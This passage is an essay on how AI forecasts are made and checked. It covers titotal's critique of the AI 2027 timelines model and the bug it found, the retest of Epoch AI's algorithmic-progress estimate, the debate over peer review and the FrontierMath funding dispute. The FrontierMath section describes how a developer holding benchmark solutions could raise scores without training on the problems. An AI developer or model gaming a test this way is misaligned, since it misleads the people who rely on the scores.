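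The AI forecasters may not have known about the academic work, although the LessWrong page and Forethought's note show that some people in their circle did. Physical distance was not always an obstacle, since Besiroglu gave MIT as his affiliation on the compute paper, and Magee and Trancik have both worked there. But people who knew about the work may not have told their colleagues. Epoch AI cited a general handbook from 2001 to support trend extrapolation as a starting point, rather than the more recent tests on dozens of technologies. Its staff may not have known of those tests, or they may have thought a general reference was enough.

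Some AI forecasters may know the academic results and doubt that they apply. In 2020, Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that Nagy and colleagues' findings applied. The AI Futures Project takes a similar view of economic history. It acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but suggests that AI could be different because "in principle AI can do everything".

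Readers can't tell from a reference list whether a forecaster had never heard of a missing paper or had read it and found it irrelevant. They would have to ask the forecaster. They can still check whether the academic work would have been useful, and it would have been useful to the AI Futures Project in at least three places.

On the choice of method, the AI Futures Project's "best guess" is that extending trends has worked better in the past than intuition alone. Meng and colleagues tested a very similar claim on six energy technologies and found that formulas forecast more accurately than experts. Their result is better evidence than a guess, though it cannot settle the question for AI.

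The AI Futures Project prefers a curve for AI's time horizon that grows faster than exponentially, because it expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, at which point the time horizon becomes infinite. Lafond's bibliography includes a 2011 article by Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and a co-author on this kind of growth in information technology. The article would give the AI Futures Project a historical case to compare with its curve, though it could not show that the time horizon will grow the same way.

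Finally, the AI Futures Project could have used the academic work to add a margin of error. As a rough check on its main model, the group extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admits that there is "something silly" about this and gives it limited weight, but attaches no range to the date. If the growth rate came from three years of data, then under Farmer and Lafond's basic formula, error in that rate would account for two thirds of the variance in a six-year forecast. With the threefold annual growth that Epoch AI reported in *AI in 2030*, for example, revenue would not reach $100 trillion until the second half of 2033.

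## Where the work appears and who checks it

Journal reviewers often point authors to earlier research they have missed. Few AI forecasts go through this review before people start to use them, because most appear first on a website and many are never submitted to a journal. Academic forecasters also post papers before review, so the difference is one of degree. But an unreviewed AI forecast can reach far more readers than an unreviewed paper on the price of solar panels.

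### From web page to journal

A forecast can appear in five kinds of place, each with its own checks.

| Outlet | Who reads the work before it appears | What they usually check |
|---|---|---|
| Web report | Colleagues and outside readers chosen by the authors | Whatever the authors ask them to |
| Forum post | Often nobody | Nothing, though readers can comment within hours |
| Preprint server | Moderators | That the paper is research and in the right subject category |
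| Conference | Several anonymous researchers, over a few months | Methods, originality and clarity |
| Journal | An editor and a few anonymous researchers | The same, often over several rounds of revision |

Reviewers at conferences and journals seldom rerun the code or collect the data again. They judge whether the method described in the paper supports the conclusion. They may well catch a badly chosen statistic or an overconfident claim, but they can easily miss a programming mistake.

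Grace and colleagues posted AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers as a preprint in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2025. The headline forecasts are the same in both versions. Reviewers of a completed survey can ask for a clearer account of it but cannot improve the questions that respondents were asked.

### How long publication takes

The next table compares seven works, two of them by academic forecasters. The other five include *Will We Run Out of Data?*, the forecast by Pablo Villalobos and others, and *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Anson Ho and others estimate how quickly developers learn to do more with the same compute.

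| Work | First posted | Formally published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues, six cost formulas | July 2012 | February 2013, *PLOS ONE* | 7 months |
| Farmer and Lafond, hindcasts on 53 technologies | February 2015 | April 2016, *Research Policy* | 14 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, training compute | February 2022 | July 2022, conference | 5 months |
| Villalobos and others, training data | October 2022 | July 2024, conference | 21 months |
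| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament | 2023 | 2025, *International Journal of Forecasting* | About 2 years |
| Grace and colleagues, survey of AI researchers | January 2024 | October 2025, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* | 21 months |
| Ho and others, algorithmic progress | March 2024 | December 2024, conference | 9 months |

In this small sample, the AI groups' work passed formal review no faster than the academics' work. It reaches readers sooner because the groups encourage people to use their results as soon as they post them.

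A delay of 21 months matters more in AI than in energy. METR's time horizon doubled every seven months until early 2025. At that rate, it would become eight times as long in 21 months, and at the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, 57 times as long. The price of solar modules, at its long-run rate, would fall by about 16 per cent over the same period.

Authors can improve their work while they wait for publication. In the first version of *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos and his co-authors expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In the conference version, they expected developers to be using all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Citations of the paper therefore need to specify the version.

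A late publication date can also make old data look new. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes AI Impacts' survey as the most recent large one and cites it by its 2025 journal date. But the respondents answered in October 2023, about seven months after GPT-4's release.

### The dispute over AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* on its own website in April 2025 and did not submit it to a journal. It released five research supplements and the code for its simulations alongside the story. Hundreds of people had commented on drafts, although some saw only parts of the text. The group also offered to pay readers who found mistakes.

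That June, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). It examined only one of the five supplements, the one that forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", and was almost as long as that supplement. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

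The simpler of the supplement's two models extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability. The horizon started at 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic judged that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, while Eli Lifland chose ten years.

They also had to choose the shape of the curve. They gave a little under half of the probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.6 and so on. Because the steps keep shrinking, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

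total time = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After 45 months the time horizon is infinite. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the two thresholds, counting a month as 167 working hours and excluding any help AI gives to AI research.

| Shape of the curve | Time to reach 1.5 months | Time to reach ten years | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
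| Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |

On the faster curve, Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as high as Jurkovic's but delays the forecast by only eight months. The starting point also has little effect. titotal reports that when a Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The change adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at 4.5 months each.

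The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time because, in its view, doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. That is a sensible way to use the curve, but it does not explain why each doubling should take 10 per cent less time rather than 5 or 15. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points and found that they matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

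### A bug and a misleading chart

titotal's most useful discovery came from running the model backwards. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research, by a factor of about 1.1 in 2025 and by much more once there is a superhuman coder. For 2022 it gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools had slowed researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made progress 3 to 30 per cent faster.

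The cause was a bug, as the AI Futures Project explains in its long response to titotal. Lifland had estimated a speed-up of 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Halfway to that point, the program took the geometric mean of the two speed-ups:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to average only the part of each speed-up above 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The program therefore made research at the halfway point more than 50% faster than he intended. Fixing this bug alone moved the predicted date nine months later.

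The group also made mistakes in presenting its work. Members had compared new AI models with their forecast using a chart on the *AI 2027* website, but the chart did not come from the forecasting model. Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative. For the more complex model, the supplement described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgment, which is reasonable, but accepted that the supplement should have made the adjustment clear.

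Public critics make mistakes too. titotal at first accused the group of leaving those dates out of the supplement, then found them in a table, apologised and corrected the article.

### The response and the new model

Lifland first replied that the critique would not move the group's median forecast significantly, then edited his comment to say that it might. AI Futures Project published its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December 2025. In it, the group reports paying $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Using Lifland's estimates, correcting all the problems the two had raised and a few the group found itself moved the simpler model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

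After the correction, the group could still claim that a superhuman coder might arrive in 2027, but not that one probably would. The group calls such corrections normal in a young field. It also cites a model by Tom Davidson in which the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2040 to about 2030 after someone corrected key inputs. This is a fair defence of the group's good faith, but it also suggests that readers should expect unreviewed models of this kind to be wrong by years.

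The two sides never agreed on the accelerating curve. The group now thinks it should have given the curve more weight, because it still expects AI to reach an infinite time horizon one day. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when. Lifland's intuition was that the bend would become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months.

Lifland and titotal also disagreed about what an uncertain model is for. titotal advises people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty rather than base decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. Lifland answers that people have to make some assumption anyway. Somebody who starts law school, for example, is assuming that AI will not soon make the degree worthless, and an explicit estimate at least lets others criticize that assumption. He has a point, but it doesn't show that a complicated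 model is better than a simple one. With only 11 data points, each extra number a forecaster has to guess is another chance to reproduce what they already believed.

At the end of December the group replaced the model with the one described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Under Lifland's median settings, the accelerating version of the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. The group attributes the five-year difference to four changes.

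| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in AI research before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| New estimates for the time horizon and other inputs | 1 year |
| Slower future growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Allowing for the compute that experiments need | 1 year |

The first row includes the bug and a more basic oversight. In the old model, AI that doubled the speed of research would double the rate of progress for ever, even though improvements get harder to find. The group had not realised it was assuming this. Eight months of new evidence about AI altered the group's forecast less than changes like these did.

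The forecasts have since moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers a somewhat lower milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then corrected two more faults that had made the model's predicted progress too fast. One was that the model left out the time needed to retrain an AI system before it can benefit from a new algorithm.

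### How fast algorithms improve

The estimate of algorithmic progress by Ho and his co-authors, most of them at Epoch AI, went through formal review. Algorithmic progress means a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The team collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They then fitted an equation relating each model's score to its size, training data and date. The team credited better algorithms with any improvement that size and data could not explain.

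By this measure, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model that takes 1,000 chips to train this year would take about 350 next year. Many forecasts of AI progress use this figure or a similar one, because forecasters need to know how much faster AI improves than its supply of chips grows.

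An estimate based on what other factors leave unexplained can include many different effects. The models came from different laboratories, which prepared their data differently, and no one had trained old and new designs side by side to see whether the improvements added up to the estimate.

Hans Gundlach and others at MIT ran that kind of test for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an implied total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without the period's main inventions, which accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other inventions, whose effects they took from published research, added less than another tenfold, for a combined gain of less than a hundredfold.

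Most of the missing gain depended on model size. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and underlies today's language models. The MIT team found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as models get larger, so experiments on small models miss most of it.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose two designs perform equally well at some small amount of compute. When compute is multiplied by C, the old design's error falls as C⁻⁰·⁰⁵ and the new one's as C⁻⁰·⁰⁶. To match the new design, the old one then needs C¹·² times the starting compute, so the new design saves a factor of C⁰·². This saving is tenfold at 100,000 times the starting compute and a hundredfold at ten billion times, even though neither algorithm has changed.

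After allowing for model size, the MIT team could account for a gain of about 6,930-fold at the scale of the largest models. The next table shows the three totals as average halving times over the 11 years.

| Estimate | Total gain, 2012 to 2023 | Average halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by Ho and others | 22,000-fold | 9 months |
| MIT, largest models | 6,930-fold | 10 months |
| MIT, small models | Under 100-fold | At least 20 months |

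For the largest models, the retest came close to the original estimate, but the explanation changed. Part of the progress that had seemed to come from a steady supply of better ideas occurred because companies were training much larger models. If growth in compute slows, this part of algorithmic progress should slow too. A forecaster who extends the trends in compute and algorithmic progress separately would then expect too much progress.

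Discovering this took new experiments, so the conference reviewers could hardly have found it by reading the paper. The retest was not fully independent, because Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of both papers. But he and his colleagues published a result that complicated his earlier work, which is somewhat reassuring.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that existing estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude. The paper asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no extra computers or people, and shows how much the answer depends on those estimates. Tadepalli argues that continued acceleration requires two things to happen fast enough: AI must take over a growing share of research tasks, and it must need less and less compute for the tasks it has already taken over.

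It is less clear whether the second condition holds. Tadepalli measures it by how many times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the figure is above 1, the acceleration can sustain itself. The central estimate is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of simulations run with different inputs. It never did so in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 per cent.

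### Review before or after publication

The economist Tyler Cowen called titotal's critique "new and excellent" in *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). Some readers concluded that the model behind *AI 2027* should have gone to a journal, where an independent editor would have chosen reviewers and the group would have had to satisfy them before publication. Instead, almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks, well before titotal's article appeared.

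A journal reviewer might also have caught the bug. Lafond and his colleagues routinely test their models on past data, and a reviewer from that tradition would probably have asked for such a test. The AI Futures Project admits that it did not check how well its model fitted the past before publishing it. Running the model backwards for three years was enough to show that something was wrong.

dynomight (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, defends the way things actually went. In this blogger's account, authors who write for journals hide their weak points, busy reviewers give the paper a quick read, and later critics are too polite to be clear. Reviewers also come from the author's own field, so they tend to share its blind spots. It would be better for people to post ideas quickly, for others to criticise them bluntly but without hostility, and for the authors to accept some points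 and explain why they reject the rest. dynomight thinks that reviewed papers contain 10 to 100 times as many mistakes as people generally believe, but offers no data for this.

Speed is a stronger argument for skipping journal review. If review had taken 21 months, as it did for AI Impacts' survey, it would have ended in January 2027, the month for which the model's accelerating version forecast the superhuman coder. titotal's review took less than three months. But the group could have posted the model and submitted it to a journal at the same time, as Farmer and Lafond did with their hindcasts.

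One of dynomight's readers pointed out a more serious weakness in open review. Machine-learning researchers already publish quickly and criticise each other in public, the reader wrote, but nearly all the criticism goes to famous papers, whereas formal review forces somebody to read the others. The *AI 2027* case supports this. titotal had intended to ignore the forecast and examined it only because it kept spreading, then worked on it in spare time and had to skip four of the five supplements.

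Publishing the code does not solve this problem, because someone still has to study it closely. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had experimented with the code before titotal did. That writer had switched off the accelerating curve because it looked suspicious, but missed many of the other faults.

Open review also has no independent referee to settle disputes. The AI Futures Project decided for itself which criticisms were right and which deserved payment. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. A journal editor would have had to rule on that question, rightly or wrongly, but online each side kept its view.

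Corrections also tend to reach fewer people than the original claim, and they can be misreported. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that newspapers including the *Guardian* made substantial errors about what had changed when they covered the group's new model. Journals have the same trouble, but they leave a fixed version that later authors can cite and correct, whereas a web model can change without notice. Lifland apologised for updating his forecast online in June 2025 before announcing it, which meant that titotal had written most of the critique about an outdated version.

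### RAND's call for independent validation

In early 2026 RAND, where the Delphi method began, reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues concluded that the field lacks independent validation of its most influential models. It also has too few forecasts with known outcomes to tell whether events that forecasters give a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time.

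Sarma and colleagues recommend the kind of scrutiny that climate models and economic projections receive. Independent researchers would challenge a model's main assumptions, vary its inputs to see which ones most affect the result, and compare its predictions with what happens. Universities, governments and other institutions should share the work so that it does not depend on any one of them. They also warn that if AI changes quickly in the late 2020s, annual assessments will come too late, so the checking cannot rely on journals alone.

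titotal did some of the first two jobs for one model. For the third, the AI Futures Project mostly grades itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it estimates that AI has progressed 70 to 90 per cent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, depending on which measures it includes and how it combines them. It dropped some older predictions from the calculation. It also discusses its worst miss, which concerned how prominent AI would be in the public mind, and wonders whether it should have chosen a different survey question to measure this. The group is open about these choices, and they may all be reasonable. But a forecaster who can choose the measures after seeing the results has too much influence over the grade, however honest the forecaster is.

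Language models wrote most of the first draft of RAND's report, and the human researchers directed them, checked the facts and revised the text. The people the RAND team thanks for comments include Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra, who both make forecasts of the kind it reviews, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about fast AI progress. Consulting forecasters is a good way to avoid misdescribing their models, but the models still need to be tested.

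Some of that testing would take little effort. To score a forecast, an independent group needs a dated copy of it and a rule, agreed in advance, for deciding what happened. To test a model such as the one behind *AI 2027*, the group could run it on only the data available at an earlier date and compare the output with later results, as Farmer and Lafond did thousands of times with cost records. METR's time-horizon data go back only to 2019, so few such tests would be possible, and their errors would be correlated. Even so, if a model could not reproduce 2024 results from 2022 data, that would be good reason to doubt it.

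## Seeking academic standing

The AI groups already have readers in government and AI companies, but scholars often ignore work that no journal or conference has reviewed. Some people close to the groups see this as a weakness. *A center applying epistemic best practices to predicting & evaluating AI progress*, a proposal for a new forecasting centre, says that not all existing organisations have "institutional legitimacy". The groups have sought this legitimacy mainly by writing papers with university researchers and by collecting data that academics need.

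### Joint work with universities

Epoch AI's closest academic partner is FutureTech, an MIT group under Neil Thompson that studies how advances in computing affect society. Thompson was already advising Epoch AI when it launched in 2022. That December he posted *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), which he wrote with Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and an economics student at the University of California, Los Angeles.

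The three authors asked how economic growth would change if scientists everywhere adopted deep learning. They used two tasks in computer vision (getting computers to interpret images) to estimate how much AI research depends on equipment and how much on people. According to Emery-Xu, AI research relies notably more on capital than traditional research does.

Research that depends more on equipment can speed up more, because a country can usually buy computers faster than it can train scientists. In Douglas and Verstyuk's model of AI research, equipment has an exponent of 0.2, so doubling it raises output by 15 per cent. With an exponent of 0.4, doubling it would raise output by 32 per cent. The argument is weak where it generalises from two vision tasks to all of science, because a biologist with a better computer still has to wait for cells to grow.

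The paper later appeared in *Research Policy*, the journal that published Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. Much of the credit went to MIT. *MIT experts expect to see an increase in researcher productivity*, in Research Professional News, attributes the work to Thompson and colleagues at FutureTech. MIT FutureTech also includes Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 paper on training compute in its own news.

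Epoch AI's staff have had papers accepted at the main machine-learning conferences too. ICML accepted their forecast of when developers will run out of training data, and their estimate of algorithmic progress, co-written with Neil Thompson, appeared in the 2024 NeurIPS proceedings, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's page *Neil Thompson*. When FutureTech retested that estimate for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, it used another Epoch AI figure, the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute for notable models, to relate its results to time. So the partnership gave Epoch AI a well-informed critic, though one who relied partly on Epoch AI's data.

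Academics have also begun to publish on Epoch AI's website. In November 2025 Parker Whitfill of MIT and Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote a newsletter there on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, arguing that the debate rests on shaky data and needs experiments.

The Forecasting Research Institute had less need for partners. Tetlock is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

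### Data without a journal

Scholars seem willing to cite data that has not been formally reviewed. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), another paper from Thompson's group, cites at least six works by Epoch AI's staff. Five are pages on Epoch AI's website, including its database of notable models. This is weak evidence of wider acceptance, since the citing researchers already worked with Epoch AI.

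Stanford University's annual AI Index, which has no such close tie, also uses the database. So does the International AI Safety Report, an assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads with the backing of about thirty governments. A bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives has also cited research by FutureTech, the academic partner.

Researchers can use a group's data without accepting its forecasts. An economist can take Epoch AI's figure for the compute used to train a model, check the reasoning that staff publish next to it, and still think that the growth in training compute is about to end. For this reason, collecting data has probably done more for Epoch AI's reputation than forecasting has.

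### Why the groups often skip journals

The usual explanation is speed. Marius Hobbhahn was on Epoch AI's founding team and now runs Apollo Research, an AI safety non-profit. He told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

A forecast that starts from last quarter's best model may well look dated by the time a conference accepts it. Forecasting methods go out of date much more slowly, and reviewers are better placed to improve them.

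Speed isn't the only reason researchers give for not publishing. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that AI safety researchers outside universities tend to give him three reasons: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to. The first is a poor reason for a forecaster, who needs to hear from people with different assumptions. But Krueger was describing the whole field of AI safety, and the forecasting groups have done more formal publishing than his list suggests.

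From the start, Epoch AI had a process for reviewing whether its publications might do harm. In the discussion under *Announcing Epoch* (2022), a reader worried that some analyses might do harm by encouraging companies to build bigger models. Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder, answered that any staff member could object to a planned publication and that the staff would then discuss it. On at least three occasions, staff dropped a project or cut details because of such worries. Such a rule doesn't make anyone responsible for finding errors in a paper.

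### Thorstad's case for peer review

The best-known critic of these habits is David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. He criticizes effective altruist research in general, including much of the work on AI, though he has ties to the movement himself. Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* introduces him as an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre with roots in effective altruism.

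In *Epistemics Part 1*, Thorstad grants that blogs and forums are accessible and describes his own blog as largely unvetted, but he objects to treating blog comments as a substitute for peer review. Unlike a journal's reviewers, commenters usually write under a known name, and the author is free to ignore them. A commenter who hopes for a grant from the foundation behind a report also has a reason to be gentle. Thorstad thinks most scholars have concluded that such work is unlikely to be worth their time, so they neither read nor respond to it.

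He cites evidence for peer review. Card and DellaVigna found in 2020 that papers with stronger recommendations from referees at four leading economics journals later received more citations. Li and Agha found something similar for medical research grants in 2015. In a survey by Mark Ware, 89 per cent of researchers said review had improved their last published paper.

This is decent evidence that reviewers can recognise work their colleagues will value. It doesn't show that reviewed forecasts are more accurate, which is what users of forecasts most want to know. Researchers cite papers they find interesting, including some that turn out to be wrong.

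Thorstad's criticism applies most strongly to the AI Futures Project, whose timelines model had a bug that an outside blogger found. It applies less to AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, which have published their best-known work in journals, though slowly.

Some people in effective altruism agree with him. *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* (2026) proposes paying for reviews as a stricter check than open comment. The author recommended a commercial service, believing it belonged to an academic publisher, and a reader corrected the mistake in an open comment.

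Paying reviewers solves only part of the problem. Thorstad wondered how organisations would respond to negative reviews. Open Philanthropy does commission reviews, but he said in 2023 that he had never heard of it scrapping a report because of them. Reviewers who cannot delay or stop a report have much less influence than a journal's referees, however expert they are.

Another plan is to create a new journal. *An Alignment Journal* calls peer review "a crucial public good" and says there is too little of it because individual reviewers gain so little. The proposed journal is for research on making AI systems do what people intend, so forecasters would still have to look elsewhere for most of their reviewers.

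### What journals turn away

In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, the economist Jakub Growiec describes trying to publish a paper on AI, economic growth and human extinction that he wrote with Klaus Prettner. Conference audiences liked the paper, but seven journals then rejected it without sending it to reviewers. One was *Futures*, a journal about anticipating the future, whose editors said the topic was outside its scope.

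An eighth attempt did reach reviewers, who complained that the paper's probabilities of extinction were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec replies that these probabilities can't be measured from past cases, because superhuman AI has never caused human extinction. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on an exact figure, since in most circumstances even a very small probability would justify spending more on prevention.

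His reply is fair, but the reviewers' complaint would worry any forecaster of unprecedented events. One paper is also too little evidence of how journals treat a whole subject. A reader who replied to Growiec had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review, after many rejections.

A more likely drawback is narrower research. Growiec finds that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors avoid risk, so a small change to an established theory is much easier to publish than a new model. The AI groups' record fits this, since their formally published work mostly measures things such as training compute, the supply of text or researchers' expectations, while Forethought's work on an industrial explosion remains a research note on a website. A group that wrote only what journals readily accept would probably drop many of the questions its donors fund it to study.

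Growiec still wants the journals to change rather than disappear. He considers peer review the best available safeguard of rigour, and fears that without it people will settle the debate about AI's future through blog posts and videos.

### Whose expertise counts

Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University doubt that technical experts have special authority over AI's long-term future in the first place. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, published in the Oxford Intersections series, divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who don't. They trace the disagreement to three questions:

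- Can something that is not biological be intelligent, and could people tell?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will progress stay exponential, continue steadily or stall?

They think science cannot settle any of these questions, so people answer them based on how they picture history. One of their examples comes from academic technology forecasting. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that humans and machines would merge in the 2040s, and took much of his data from Theodore Modis, who publishes mainly in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Modis thinks Kurzweil mistook the middle of an S-curve for endless exponential growth.

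Modis's curves have not been very accurate either. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. In the United States, it has since reached about 92 per cent. Modis had called his forecast notional, but it appeared in the field's leading journal.

Fisher and Severini also distrust surveys of AI experts. Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014) relied on polls in which most respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. AI Impacts' 2023 survey avoided this problem by inviting a much wider range of researchers.

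The two authors want political theorists and philosophers of history, science and technology to join the debate. They blame universities as well as the technology industry for the debate's poor quality, since scholars have tended to dismiss long-range questions about technology, especially when outsiders raise them. They argue that the debate has practical consequences because governments and companies that believe powerful AI is inevitable will race to build it first, which helps make it inevitable.

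Fisher and Severini are probably right about forecasts for fifty years ahead, but for shorter periods, evidence helps more than they allow. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts show how fast errors grow with the forecast horizon, which bears directly on how far ahead people can predict. It took only 20 months to find that METR's trend was too slow. Academic technology forecasters would therefore be an obvious addition to the debate, but Fisher and Severini leave them off their list.

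Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study the people in AI safety rather than their predictions. They describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They think forecasting helps hold this community together, along with three other activities: web forums and career advice, safety research, and prize competitions. If so, members might undervalue a forecast that clashed with their beliefs.

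Shazeda Ahmed began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field heavily. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors accepted this money as an ordinary grant without asking what cause it served. University researchers can therefore become part of the community without noticing.

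The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors gathered papers on AI and power that had struggled to find a publisher. The editors arranged for the contributors to review each other's papers, a process one editor called "supportive". They believed that earlier reviewers had resisted criticism of the AI field, and they may have been right. But contributors who share a complaint are likely to overlook the same faults, which is the problem critics see in AI safety.

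Someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where they drew three comments, none of which discussed the argument. One reader found the text hard to follow and couldn't locate its main point, the poster explained that someone else had written the paper, and a third person recommended better formatting.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) tries to turn Ahmed's description into rules. It warns that researchers in a close-knit field may come to think alike, and proposes requiring them to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can challenge them. Several forecasting groups already do this, but it helps only if outsiders examine the materials closely.

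### The FrontierMath dispute

Scholars also judge a group by its independence, and Epoch AI damaged its reputation over its mathematics test, FrontierMath. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for the test. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Few people knew about this arrangement when the test came out.

| Date | What Epoch AI or its staff disclosed |
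|---|---|
| November 2024 | The test, with no mention of OpenAI |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI's support, in a one-line acknowledgement on the day OpenAI announced a record score |
| By 19 January 2025 | OpenAI's access to most of the problems and solutions, after a contractor complained publicly |
| By 24 January 2025 | An apology and a fuller account, including OpenAI's ownership of the problems |

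OpenAI's o3 model set the record. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the benchmark's problems. They had signed agreements to keep their work secret, and most believed only Epoch AI would use it.

The complaint appeared in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Besiroglu replied there that the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Fortune (2025) reported his apology to a much wider audience. He also said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

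Several readers thought that promise was inadequate because a company with the answers can use them to improve its models without training on the problems. It can test many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, far more often than if it had to send each model to Epoch AI for marking. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, and would have refused to help a company improve its models. One defender of the project accepted that risk but expected the public to gain more from knowing how capable AI was becoming.

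Besiroglu's first reply also gave a misleading impression of the main safeguard. He wrote that OpenAI had not seen a separate "hold-out set" of problems, which let Epoch AI check scores independently. In *bruce's Shortform*, bruce pointed out that Epoch AI's lead mathematician had written at about the same time that staff were still developing this set. The mathematician believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until the independent test was finished.

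The fuller account, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, describes a hold-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI also concedes in it that the contract had never barred it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Staff had told only some of them. Epoch AI promised to tell every future contributor about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information.

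Journals commonly require authors to declare who paid for their research. Such a rule would have forced Epoch AI to name OpenAI in November or hold the paper back. A group can get this benefit of academic publishing without submitting anything to a journal by adopting the same rule, which takes almost no time to follow.

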